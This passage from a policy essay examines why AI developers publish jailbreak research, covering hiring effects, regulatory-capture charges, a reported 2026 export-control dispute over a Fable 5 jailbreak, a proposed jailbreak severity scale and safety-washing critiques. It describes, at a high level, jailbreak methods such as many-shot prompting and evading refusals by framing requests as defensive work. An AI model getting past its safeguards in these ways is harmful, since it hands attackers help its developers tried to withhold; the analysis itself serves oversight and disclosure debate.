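A researcher could help answer this by using hiring records to count applications to a company's safety team in the months before and after a jailbreak paper. A rise alone would prove little. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude 3 a month before the many-shot paper, and the model probably attracted applicants too. The researcher would need to compare the safety team with a team that the paper shouldn't affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monthly applications rose from 200 to 300 for the safety team and from 1,000 to 1,400 for the product team. The product team's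 40% growth would have taken the safety team to 280 anyway, so the paper could account for at most about 20 of the 100 extra applications. The study should also count departures, since Wu's results suggest that some authors will leave.

Surveys could reach people whom hiring records miss, such as researchers who never applied. An employer or an independent researcher could ask safety researchers to choose between imaginary job offers that differ in salary, computing resources and freedom to publish flaws in the employer's models. Their choices would show how much salary they would give up for that freedom, which Stern estimated for biologists. Asking recent recruits which papers they had read before applying would be easier but less reliable, because people who have just joined a company tend to remember its research fondly.

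Even if publishing a jailbreak clearly increased job applications, that wouldn't show that the company published it in order to recruit. To establish the motive, outsiders would need to see how managers discussed the paper before approving it, or how the company's publication policy changed when it was struggling to hire. Companies have these records and the application figures, but little reason to share them.

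## Positioning with regulators

Governments can restrict the AI models that companies sell, so a company might publish a jailbreak to influence officials. Critics suspect the leading developers of frightening governments into passing rules that hurt smaller competitors. A company might also want to show officials that it is keeping its promises.

### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture means that companies have bent regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. Applied to jailbreaks, the argument has four premises:

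1. Publishing flaws in AI models makes AI look more dangerous.
2. Governments respond to the apparent danger with rules.
3. The rules burden smaller rivals more than they burden the company that published.
4. The company publishes because it wants this to happen.

The argument needs all four. If the company didn't intend the result, publishing might still help it, but only as a side effect.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. He was criticising Anthropic's warnings and lobbying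 in general, so applying his accusation to jailbreak papers is an extrapolation.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a Californian law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them used Claude, and that he would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

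Amodei seems to have expected the accusation. Before the bill passed, he said Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

The exemption largely answers the complaint about start-ups. Suppose that complying with a law costs any company $10 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company that earns $200 million, 2% at $500 million and 0.1% at $10 billion. The exemption spares the companies that would suffer most, although a company just above the threshold still pays twenty times as much, relative to its revenue, as the $10 billion company. Anthropic was one of the smaller companies that the law covered. Its annualised revenue was about $7 billion when Amodei replied, and Google and Meta earn many times that.

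A rule can also hurt rivals of any size if the company that wanted it already complies. Anthropic had published a safety protocol long before SB 53 required one, so the law required little new work from it, but OpenAI and Google had also published theirs.

Published jailbreaks make a stronger case against open-weight models than against closed ones. A company that runs its own model can add a classifier to stop a new jailbreak, but a developer that lets people download its model can't make them keep the classifier switched on. A law requiring strong protection against jailbreaks would therefore favour companies that keep their models closed, and those companies could cite published jailbreaks as a reason to pass it.

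*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. Amodei defended Anthropic on X, writing that it tried hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He said he wanted rules to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Sacks replied that a regulator would be a DMV for AI, like the American agency that licenses drivers, and that models would have to queue for its approval. Kahn thought Sacks was offering a false choice. Large restaurant chains probably do cope with regulation more easily than small restaurants, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with food-safety rules.

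Anyone can compare Amodei's claim with the laws Anthropic has supported. His intentions are harder to check, and his accusers mostly infer them from how Anthropic would benefit.

Jailbreak papers would also be an odd way to pursue regulatory capture. The publisher's own model often looks the most dangerous in them, so officials may restrict it first. A company that wanted to alarm officials about its rivals would do better to publish flaws only in the rivals' models, and the main cases since 2024 include no clear example of this. When Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking, it said that the leading models didn't yet pose catastrophic risks, which would more likely reassure officials than alarm them.

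### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their models before release, with help from outside experts, and to report publicly on the models' limitations. They also promised to share information with one another, and with governments, academics and civil society, about attempts to get around safeguards.

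In July 2023, Anthropic, Microsoft and other AI companies promised the White House that they would share information about attempts to circumvent safeguards with other developers, governments, civil society and academics. Anthropic did much of this nine months later, when it briefed rival developers on many-shot jailbreaking and then published a paper on it. Microsoft also told other developers about Crescendo and Skeleton Key. The private briefings kept the promise to share with other developers, and a public paper was an easy way to reach academics and civil society. A company could also point to such a publication as proof that it was keeping its promises.

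A company seeking regulatory capture would stress how dangerous the flaw was and how little anyone could do about it, while a company showing that it had kept its voluntary promises would stress its own prompt response, to persuade officials to let the industry regulate itself. Anthropic's 2024 post has some of both, because it reported one defence that had only delayed the attack and another that had worked well. Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing, and neither regulation nor its voluntary commitments was among them.

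If companies publish jailbreaks to impress governments, they would presumably mention them when they address governments. Nobody appears to have counted how often developers cite their jailbreak papers in formal submissions to officials, but Anthropic's public statements during its disputes with the Trump administration offer some evidence. In October 2025 Amodei listed the company's credentials with the government, including a $200 million defence agreement and an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, but did not mention its research on jailbreaks. When the government restricted Fable 5 eight months later, Anthropic relied on its safeguards and recent test results, and the main text of its statements did not cite many-shot jailbreaking or the 2025 public challenge.

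That is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic wrote its jailbreak papers for officials. But a paper about Claude 2.0 would not have helped much in an argument about a new model, and the administration in office by 2025 was less receptive to safety research than the administration that had obtained the commitments.

### Fable 5 and the export controls

In June 2026 a jailbreak did lead a government to impose restrictions. Nobody had published it, and the restrictions fell on Anthropic.

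Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon had several interests in the matter. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It sells access to Claude through its cloud service and also builds its own AI models. It was a partner in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to secure their software.

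On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused. Sacks denied any link with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government and accused the company of inconsistency, because it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

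Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court.

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

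In its earlier June statement, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique found flaws. On 30 June it added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said that these demonstrations were the main worry. So Anthropic's first account left out what seems to have troubled Amazon most. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

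Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's unpublished report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers tested the models on code with known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. They got past Fable 5's refusals by making ordinary defensive requests, then needed several manual steps to turn the answers into test scripts. She concluded that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying to would only make the model worse for defenders.

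She was partly right about the fix. Anthropic's new classifier did block the technique, but at the cost of more false alarms.

Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. She had some independence, since she sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee and was publicly criticising that department. Axios reported that the administration was casting her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her technical points. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its order, but she acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report when they backed her.

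Fable 5's safeguards had also shown some weakness before the launch. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's own model card for the finding that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic could still say that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but someone who read only that claim would overestimate the safeguards.

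### What rests on unnamed sources

Much of the story of 11 and 12 June comes from anonymous sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) is the fullest reconstruction and draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people on various sides. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* add other accounts. The table separates what people said on the record from what they said anonymously.

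| Question | On the record | From unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| How did officials learn of the jailbreak? | Sacks said that a trusted partner came forward. | Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on a White House call about something else, then told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. |
| Had the government asked Amazon for its views? | Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security and that it keeps the details private. | A source whom Nolan cites from Politico said that it had. |
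| Did other companies complain? | No company has said so. | Axios reports calls from at least five others. |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Anthropic said that the order arrived at 5:21 pm. Sacks said that Amodei had already refused to act. | Someone on Anthropic's side described a call at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline and no details. Officials described hours of trying to persuade the company. |
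| Did suspected Chinese access play a part? | Anthropic said that the White House had not raised it in their talks about the jailbreak. | Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. |

Both accounts of Amazon's role could be true. Officials may have asked Amazon what it thought of the new model, and Jassy may then have brought up the finding on a call about another subject. But unless officials had asked first, Amazon was volunteering a flaw in a competitor's product to people who could shut that product down, rather than answering a government's question about security. Amazon's statement suggests that someone had sought its advice, but doesn't confirm it.

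Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Those sources were close to Amazon, and the remark makes Amazon look less like it was attacking one company. The government restricted only Anthropic's models. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

Officials may also have been looking for a reason to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. If the report is right, the jailbreak explains the timing of the controls better than the government's reasons for wanting them.

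Even some of Anthropic's defenders thought it had handled the day badly. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted nearly all of Anthropic's account of the facts and called the order unjustified, but he thought the company should have taken Fable 5 offline when officials insisted, then continued to argue its case.

The order of 12 June required Anthropic to get government approval before offering the models to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. On 30 June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

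### What a private report shows about motive

Amazon gave its findings to a developer and a government but has not published them. The public knows the report mainly through Anthropic and an expert Anthropic chose, and other researchers cannot repeat the tests. A published jailbreak paper lets other companies check their own models and critics check the findings.

The secrecy narrows down Amazon's possible motives. A company can't win recruits, customers or scientific credit with a report that hardly anyone may read, so Amazon either wanted to warn officials, wanted to influence them, or habitually answers their questions. Commercial sabotage is possible, because Amazon also competes with Anthropic. But it looks unlikely, since Amazon lost a product that it sold to its own cloud customers and put a $13 billion investment at risk, and there would have been cheaper ways to harm a competitor.

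The case also shows that a company can reach regulators without publishing anything. A company that wants officials to worry about a rival can phone them, as Jassy did. A call is quicker and quieter than a paper, and it avoids the retaliation that a public attack might provoke. When a company publishes anyway, a wish to influence officials is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Officials also responded to perceived danger much as the capture argument predicts, but the burden fell on Anthropic, the company that had done most to describe the danger. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reported that some observers thought Anthropic had invited the controls by dwelling on Mythos's hacking abilities. The Decoder itself thought the government mainly wanted control over a powerful technology. If Anthropic had hoped for rules that would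 hurt its rivals, the plan failed badly. That failure doesn't rule out the intention, but the events of June 2026 give companies less reason to try the same thing.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the controls could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models, as Nolan reported. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to consider that officials may order the model off the market. Publishing such findings is now riskier than it was for Anthropic in 2024, which makes the decision to publish more informative.

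### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about whether Amazon's finding was serious, and they had no agreed way to settle the question. According to Herrera and Nolan, Politico reported on 18 June that the two sides were negotiating a deal that would restore access and include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It then published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

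The scale rates jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or techniques |
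| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort attackers need to turn it into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, for example when no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

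If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe, but one that did so today would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

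Anthropic had used the same reasoning to defend Fable 5, arguing that weaker models could do what Amazon's report described. If the scale had existed on 12 June, Anthropic could have rated the finding CJS-0 and told officials that an industry standard supported its argument. It wrote the rule after making that argument, while it was negotiating over the same case.

The rule can be right even though it suits Anthropic. Restricting a model doesn't protect anyone if attackers can get the same help from another, and it takes a useful tool from defenders. CNAS independently reached a similar view. Four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, CNAS published an analysis with four axes of its own, one of which gives low severity to jailbreaks that unlock abilities already available elsewhere. The security leaders who signed the open letter made much the same point about Fable 5.

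The scale could also work against Anthropic. Because assessors can't lower a rating, the company would find it hard to play down a broad jailbreak that gave real help to experts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that laboratories listen to reports from FAR.AI but dispute their severity and decide on their own when to update safeguards. Published criteria at least let a researcher show which score the developer got wrong.

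It is hard to decide what counts as the capability gain. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, and finding those doesn't require an exceptional model. Their test could show that the safeguards had let a request through, but not whether the same technique would have let Fable 5 find flaws that no other model could. An assessor who rates only the demonstrated results will put the gain at zero, but one who considers what the technique might unlock may rate it higher. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. That addresses the right question, but outsiders can't check the claim without the report.

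Comparing a flaw with existing tools creates another problem when several models share it. Suppose attackers can jailbreak three companies' models and get the same dangerous help from each. If a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool, each company can rate its own flaw at zero by pointing to the other two, and none has a serious problem to report. The public is in as much danger as if everyone used a single model with the flaw.

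A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero on the discoverability axis, and the maximum once it is public. This makes sense as a measure of danger, since more attackers can use a public technique. It also means that researchers can raise a jailbreak's official severity by publishing it, and that developers with strict non-disclosure terms will tend to have lower severity ratings. A developer's claim that its model has no critical jailbreaks may therefore partly reflect how well it has kept researchers from publishing them.

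Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) welcomes a common scale but doubts that AI developers should own it. Security teams have used CVSS to score software flaws for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber argues that companies scoring their own models would face the same doubts as software makers scoring their own products. It would prefer that the scale belong to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that maintains security standards. The article's author isn't neutral either, because he helped found OWASP's competing scoring system for AI, although Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founders.

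Resilient Cyber also warns against relying on a single number, because the same jailbreak technique poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS has the same weakness, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using it as the basis for telling federal agencies which flaws to fix.

Besides scoring, Anthropic promised the government on 30 June early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary security standard for the industry. It was also setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. These promises are more specific than those of 2023. Anthropic said that rules of this kind should become law and apply equally to all leading developers.

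This is the best evidence for the capture argument. A company with billions in revenue can pay for a permanent monitoring team and lend staff to government testers, but a small developer building its first powerful model may not be able to. Whether that amounts to capture depends on where lawmakers set the threshold, as it did with SB 53. Anthropic also made the promises for a more immediate reason, to get its best model back on sale.

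The companies have kept working on a shared scale. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic and its drafting partners, so the proposal has wider industry support, but it still comes from the companies whose models it would rate.

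CNAS wants the government to take over scoring jailbreaks from developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and judge their severity. The same process would authorise public disclosure, so a company might need permission from the Commerce Department, which had restricted Fable 5, before publishing a jailbreak of its own model.

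## The charge of safety-washing

Critics of AI companies adapted the term "safety-washing" from "greenwashing", which means making a company look greener than it is. Safety-washing means publicising safety work to make a company or product look safer than it is. With jailbreaks, the charge is that a company admits to a few flaws so that people will trust it about the rest.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

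The Concise Oxford English Dictionary defined greenwash as disinformation, which implies lying. But *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) pointed out that campaigners were usually complaining about companies that publicised their successes and left out the rest. The cruise line Royal Caribbean, for example, promoted its advanced wastewater treatment but had fitted it to only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. Some American electricity companies reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary government programme while their total emissions rose. The programme let them report only their successful projects.

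Lyon and Maxwell defined greenwash as selective disclosure, or "telling the truth, but not the whole truth". A company releases good news about its environmental or social record and withholds bad news, so that its image is better than it deserves.

A jailbreak report could be safety-washing even though the company is releasing bad news about itself, because some bad news can improve a company's image. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes companies that respond to pressure by disclosing "relatively benign impacts", which makes them look open and hides their true performance. A developer that admits to a mild flaw might gain in the same way, because readers take the admission as a sign of honesty.

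*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for passing off improvements in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. The researchers combined each model's results on standard tests, such as maths and reasoning, into one ability score, then compared that score with results on safety tests across several dozen models. About half of the safety tests correlated closely with ability. For one that measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was 81%. A company could do better on such tests simply by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as a safety achievement.

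On the three jailbreak tests that Ren and colleagues tried, by contrast, resistance had a correlation with ability of −28% to −43%, so more capable models tended to resist slightly less well. The later competition data that Davies presented also showed only a weak link between resistance and ability. A company therefore can't improve its jailbreak results just by building a bigger model, which makes them, in this narrow sense, hard to use for safety-washing.

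*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper, cites Ren and colleagues but uses "safety-washing" more broadly, for organisations that appear safe because they disclose information or meet formal measures that don't make anything safer. Jailbreak reports could be safety-washing in this wider sense.

### Neighbouring practices

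Safety-washing is easy to confuse with other things companies do to influence opinion. They differ mainly in what the audience ends up believing.

| Practice | What the audience comes to believe | Is the belief mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation management | The company is responsible or competent | Not necessarily, since the company may deserve its reputation |
| Marketing | The product is worth buying | Not necessarily |
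| Hype about danger | The product is extremely powerful | Sometimes |
| Safety-washing | The company or product is safer than it really is | Always |

A company can do any of these, or several at once, without making a false statement. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release without strong safeguards is promoting both the model's power and the company's caution. That is safety-washing only if the safeguards are weaker than the company leads people to think.

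Critics often accuse a company of both hype, meaning that it exaggerates the danger, and safety-washing, meaning that it plays the danger down. Both accusations can be true if the company exaggerates what future models might do and understates what is wrong with its current ones.

### What the critics say

Much of the academic criticism is about red teaming, the testing that produces many jailbreak reports. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red teaming was security theatre, a measure that reassures people without protecting them. They examined six exercises, most of them by AI companies, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to decide against releasing the model. Companies had no common standard for what to disclose. Only three of the six exercises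 led to published examples of harmful output, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems.

Feffer and colleagues thought red teaming was useful, and in all six cases it had found problems that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They said that presenting it as a remedy for every possible risk would "verge on security theater", a more limited conclusion than their title suggests. They objected to companies and officials using it to quiet concern about AI in general, and did not claim that any particular report of a flaw was insincere. One of the exercises they examined, on an early Claude model, had led to the release of all 38,961 attacks for others to use.

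Spelda and Stritecky (2025), who study security politics at Charles University in Prague, build on that work in *Security practices in AI development*. They argue that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model's safety because no test can cover everything it might do. In their account, companies respond by tacitly admitting that current methods fall short and announcing research to address the problem, which calms the public and helps the companies keep developing their products. They think this also helped persuade the Biden administration to treat red teaming as a sufficient safety measure. Their argument is more about the effect of the announcements than the motive, since a company could make them sincerely.

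Two other papers from 2025 discuss how well red teaming works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticizes testers for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's red team acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and responded with lessons from its own testing.

Most of the critics writing in 2026 are concerned with the companies' warnings of catastrophe:

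- The technology critic Paris Marx argues that stories about rogue AI agents attract press coverage and impress potential investors (Marx, 2026, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*).
- Atal Ahmadzai, in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), accuses companies of staging a panic to invite regulation that protects the powerful.
- Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. An Associated Press story carried her remarks (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).
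- Uljan Sharka, who runs a rival AI company in Europe, called the safety message from OpenAI and Anthropic "a big lie", as VandeHei (2026) reported in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*. Sharka would gain customers if people agreed.

In the Associated Press story, Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. If testing led to that pause, the pause would be the kind of decision that Feffer and colleagues did not find in their six cases.

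Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the warnings are not a ploy. Researchers with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Some company leaders also held these views long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

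This is a good answer to the claim that the fear is fake, but it doesn't settle whether companies choose which jailbreaks to report in order to look good. Someone who sincerely fears future AI can still prefer not to publish an embarrassing flaw in a current product. Shoker's complaint about distraction doesn't apply well to jailbreak reports, however, because a report that today's chatbots will explain how to make a weapon draws attention to a present harm.

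*why i think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to the charge of safety-washing. Its author says AI companies engage in "align-washing", using safety research to market themselves as careful and avoid stricter rules. This post, too, is about safety research in general. None of these critics makes a full case against jailbreak reports, but their claims can be combined to make one.

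### The argument in four premises

1. The company chooses which flaws to publish.
2. It publishes flaws that are mild, that its rivals share, or that it has already fixed.
3. Readers take its candour about these flaws as a sign that it is candid about all of them.
4. The company knows that readers do this.

If all four are true, the company is knowingly using honest reports to appear safer than it is.

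Companies don't control everything the public learns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although that model had resisted FAR.AI's tests in July 2026. Anthropic has also given up some control. In October 2026 it gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access close to that of its own risk teams. According to *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026), METR will publish its assessments and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

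But this is one evaluator at one company, Anthropic decides what the categories cover, and bug bounty participants are still under non-disclosure agreements. Developers have also differed widely in what they report. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's comparison of their safety documents, found that OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards, but not yet for the newer o3. Anthropic had reported how dangerous Claude 3 and 3.5 were when they seldom refused, but not how well their safeguards worked. Google had done the opposite for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. This premise is largely true of the flaws that companies find themselves.

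Several of the published flaws were serious. Many-shot jailbreaking worked on every model Anthropic compared, and simple retraining didn't fix it. The classifier challenge ended with a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's new defence, and Anthropic announced the jailbreak within days.

A critic can reply that jailbreaks of that period did little harm. The security researcher Tim Van hamme argued this in *Jailbreaking*, a post on his company's blog. He wrote that companies "do not care about jailbreaking" and that he couldn't entirely disagree, since a jailbroken chatbot mostly repeated what people could find in textbooks or online. He expected this to change as models became more capable, and by 2026 it had, at least for hacking.

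The critic's better reply is that a flaw can be serious for the public and still do the company little harm, most clearly when all the leading models share it. If "mild" is meant in that sense, the premise that published flaws are mild fits many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Skeleton Key well. It fits the classifier challenge less well, because only Anthropic's system failed.

Nobody outside a company can easily check whether it is holding back worse flaws than the ones it publishes. If a company knows of ten flaws, two of them serious, and publishes four at random, there is a one-in-three chance that none of the four is serious. A few mild reports are therefore compatible with fair selection, but a company that wanted to hide its worst flaws would also publish only mild ones.

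One objection to this charge is that readers aren't easily misled. Informed customers already assume that every model can be jailbroken, and a sceptical reader can assume the worst about anything a company leaves out.

Lyon and Maxwell's model shows why scepticism isn't enough. In a simple version, a company has two products, each equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). For each product, the company has an even chance of finding out which it is. It can withhold a result but can't lie about it. If it announces that one product is good and doesn't mention the other, a sensible reader works out that there is a two-thirds chance the company doesn't know about the other product and a one-third chance it is hiding a failure. The reader therefore values the two products together at about 1.33. If the company is hiding a failure, they are worth 1, so it gains about 0.33. If it doesn't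 know, they are worth 1.5 on average, so it loses about 0.17. Hiding a failure therefore benefits a company at the expense of honest ones, even when the reader reasons correctly.

The model applies to jailbreaks only if readers take an admitted flaw as a good sign about the company, and the evidence for that is mixed. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, says airlines discovered that voicing a fear about themselves was worse than saying nothing, because passengers then associated the fear with the airline. If AI customers react the same way, publishing a jailbreak makes the company look less safe.

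Some careful readers do give credit, even reluctantly. *fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a LessWrong post, criticises the "partial transparency" of OpenAI and Anthropic but still ranks them above Amazon, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind for openness. That comparison may well be fair, but it doesn't show that the author trusts either company about what it hasn't published. None of the critics measured how readers respond to a published jailbreak, so this is the weakest of the four premises.

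People within a company have different aims. If safety papers are easy to publish at Anthropic, as Carlini said, perhaps nobody there ever chooses a particular flaw to publish to make the company look good.

But somebody approves these reports, and companies employ people to predict how the public will react. They needn't be cynical to know that a frank report can win praise. Even if nobody foresaw the praise, a report that left readers thinking the company safer than it was would still be safety-washing, because the definition depends on the impression the company gives. The company's knowledge affects how much blame it deserves.

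### Hard cases

A company might publish a true warning about a jailbreak on the day it launches a model that resists the attack. The timing shows that it wants sales, but if the new model is as resistant as the company says, the launch is marketing that doesn't mislead readers about safety. It becomes safety-washing if the company leaves out another attack that works on the new model. A company can also leave an attack out of its announcement but disclose it elsewhere, as when Anthropic announced that testers had found no universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 and left UK AISI's more limited jailbreak to the model card.

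Managers may approve a sincere researcher's report for the publicity, and this misleads no one if the report gives a fair picture. But selecting among several honest reports can mislead. Suppose ten teams each write an honest paper about a flaw, and managers approve only the three that make the company look good. Each published paper is accurate, but together they give a false picture. The researchers may not even know about the other seven papers. Their sincerity also makes the false picture more convincing, since readers who trust the researchers are likely to trust the selection.

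Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call "safety by association". People tend to assume that work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is about safety, whatever it contains. A company could benefit from that assumption without asking any researcher to mislead anyone.

A company that publishes every flaw and fixes none is doing something wrong, but it isn't safety-washing in Lyon and Maxwell's sense, because it has disclosed everything. In *The Big Whine*, Baker (2026) compares AI companies that warn of disaster to a fertiliser company that tells people its product is a terrible carcinogen and keeps making it by the truckload. He thinks AI companies would shut down if they believed their warnings. His imaginary company is reckless or doesn't believe what it says, but it hasn't made the fertiliser look safe.

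The wider definition counts disclosure that doesn't improve safety as safety-washing, so it would include the company that fixes nothing. That seems too broad, because a customer who knows about every flaw can stop using the product and a researcher can work on a defence. The company would be safety-washing if it led readers to believe that it was repairing the flaws. Security researchers usually publish after a fix, so some readers might assume the flaws were being repaired unless the company said otherwise.

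### What defenders gain, and why companies might go quiet

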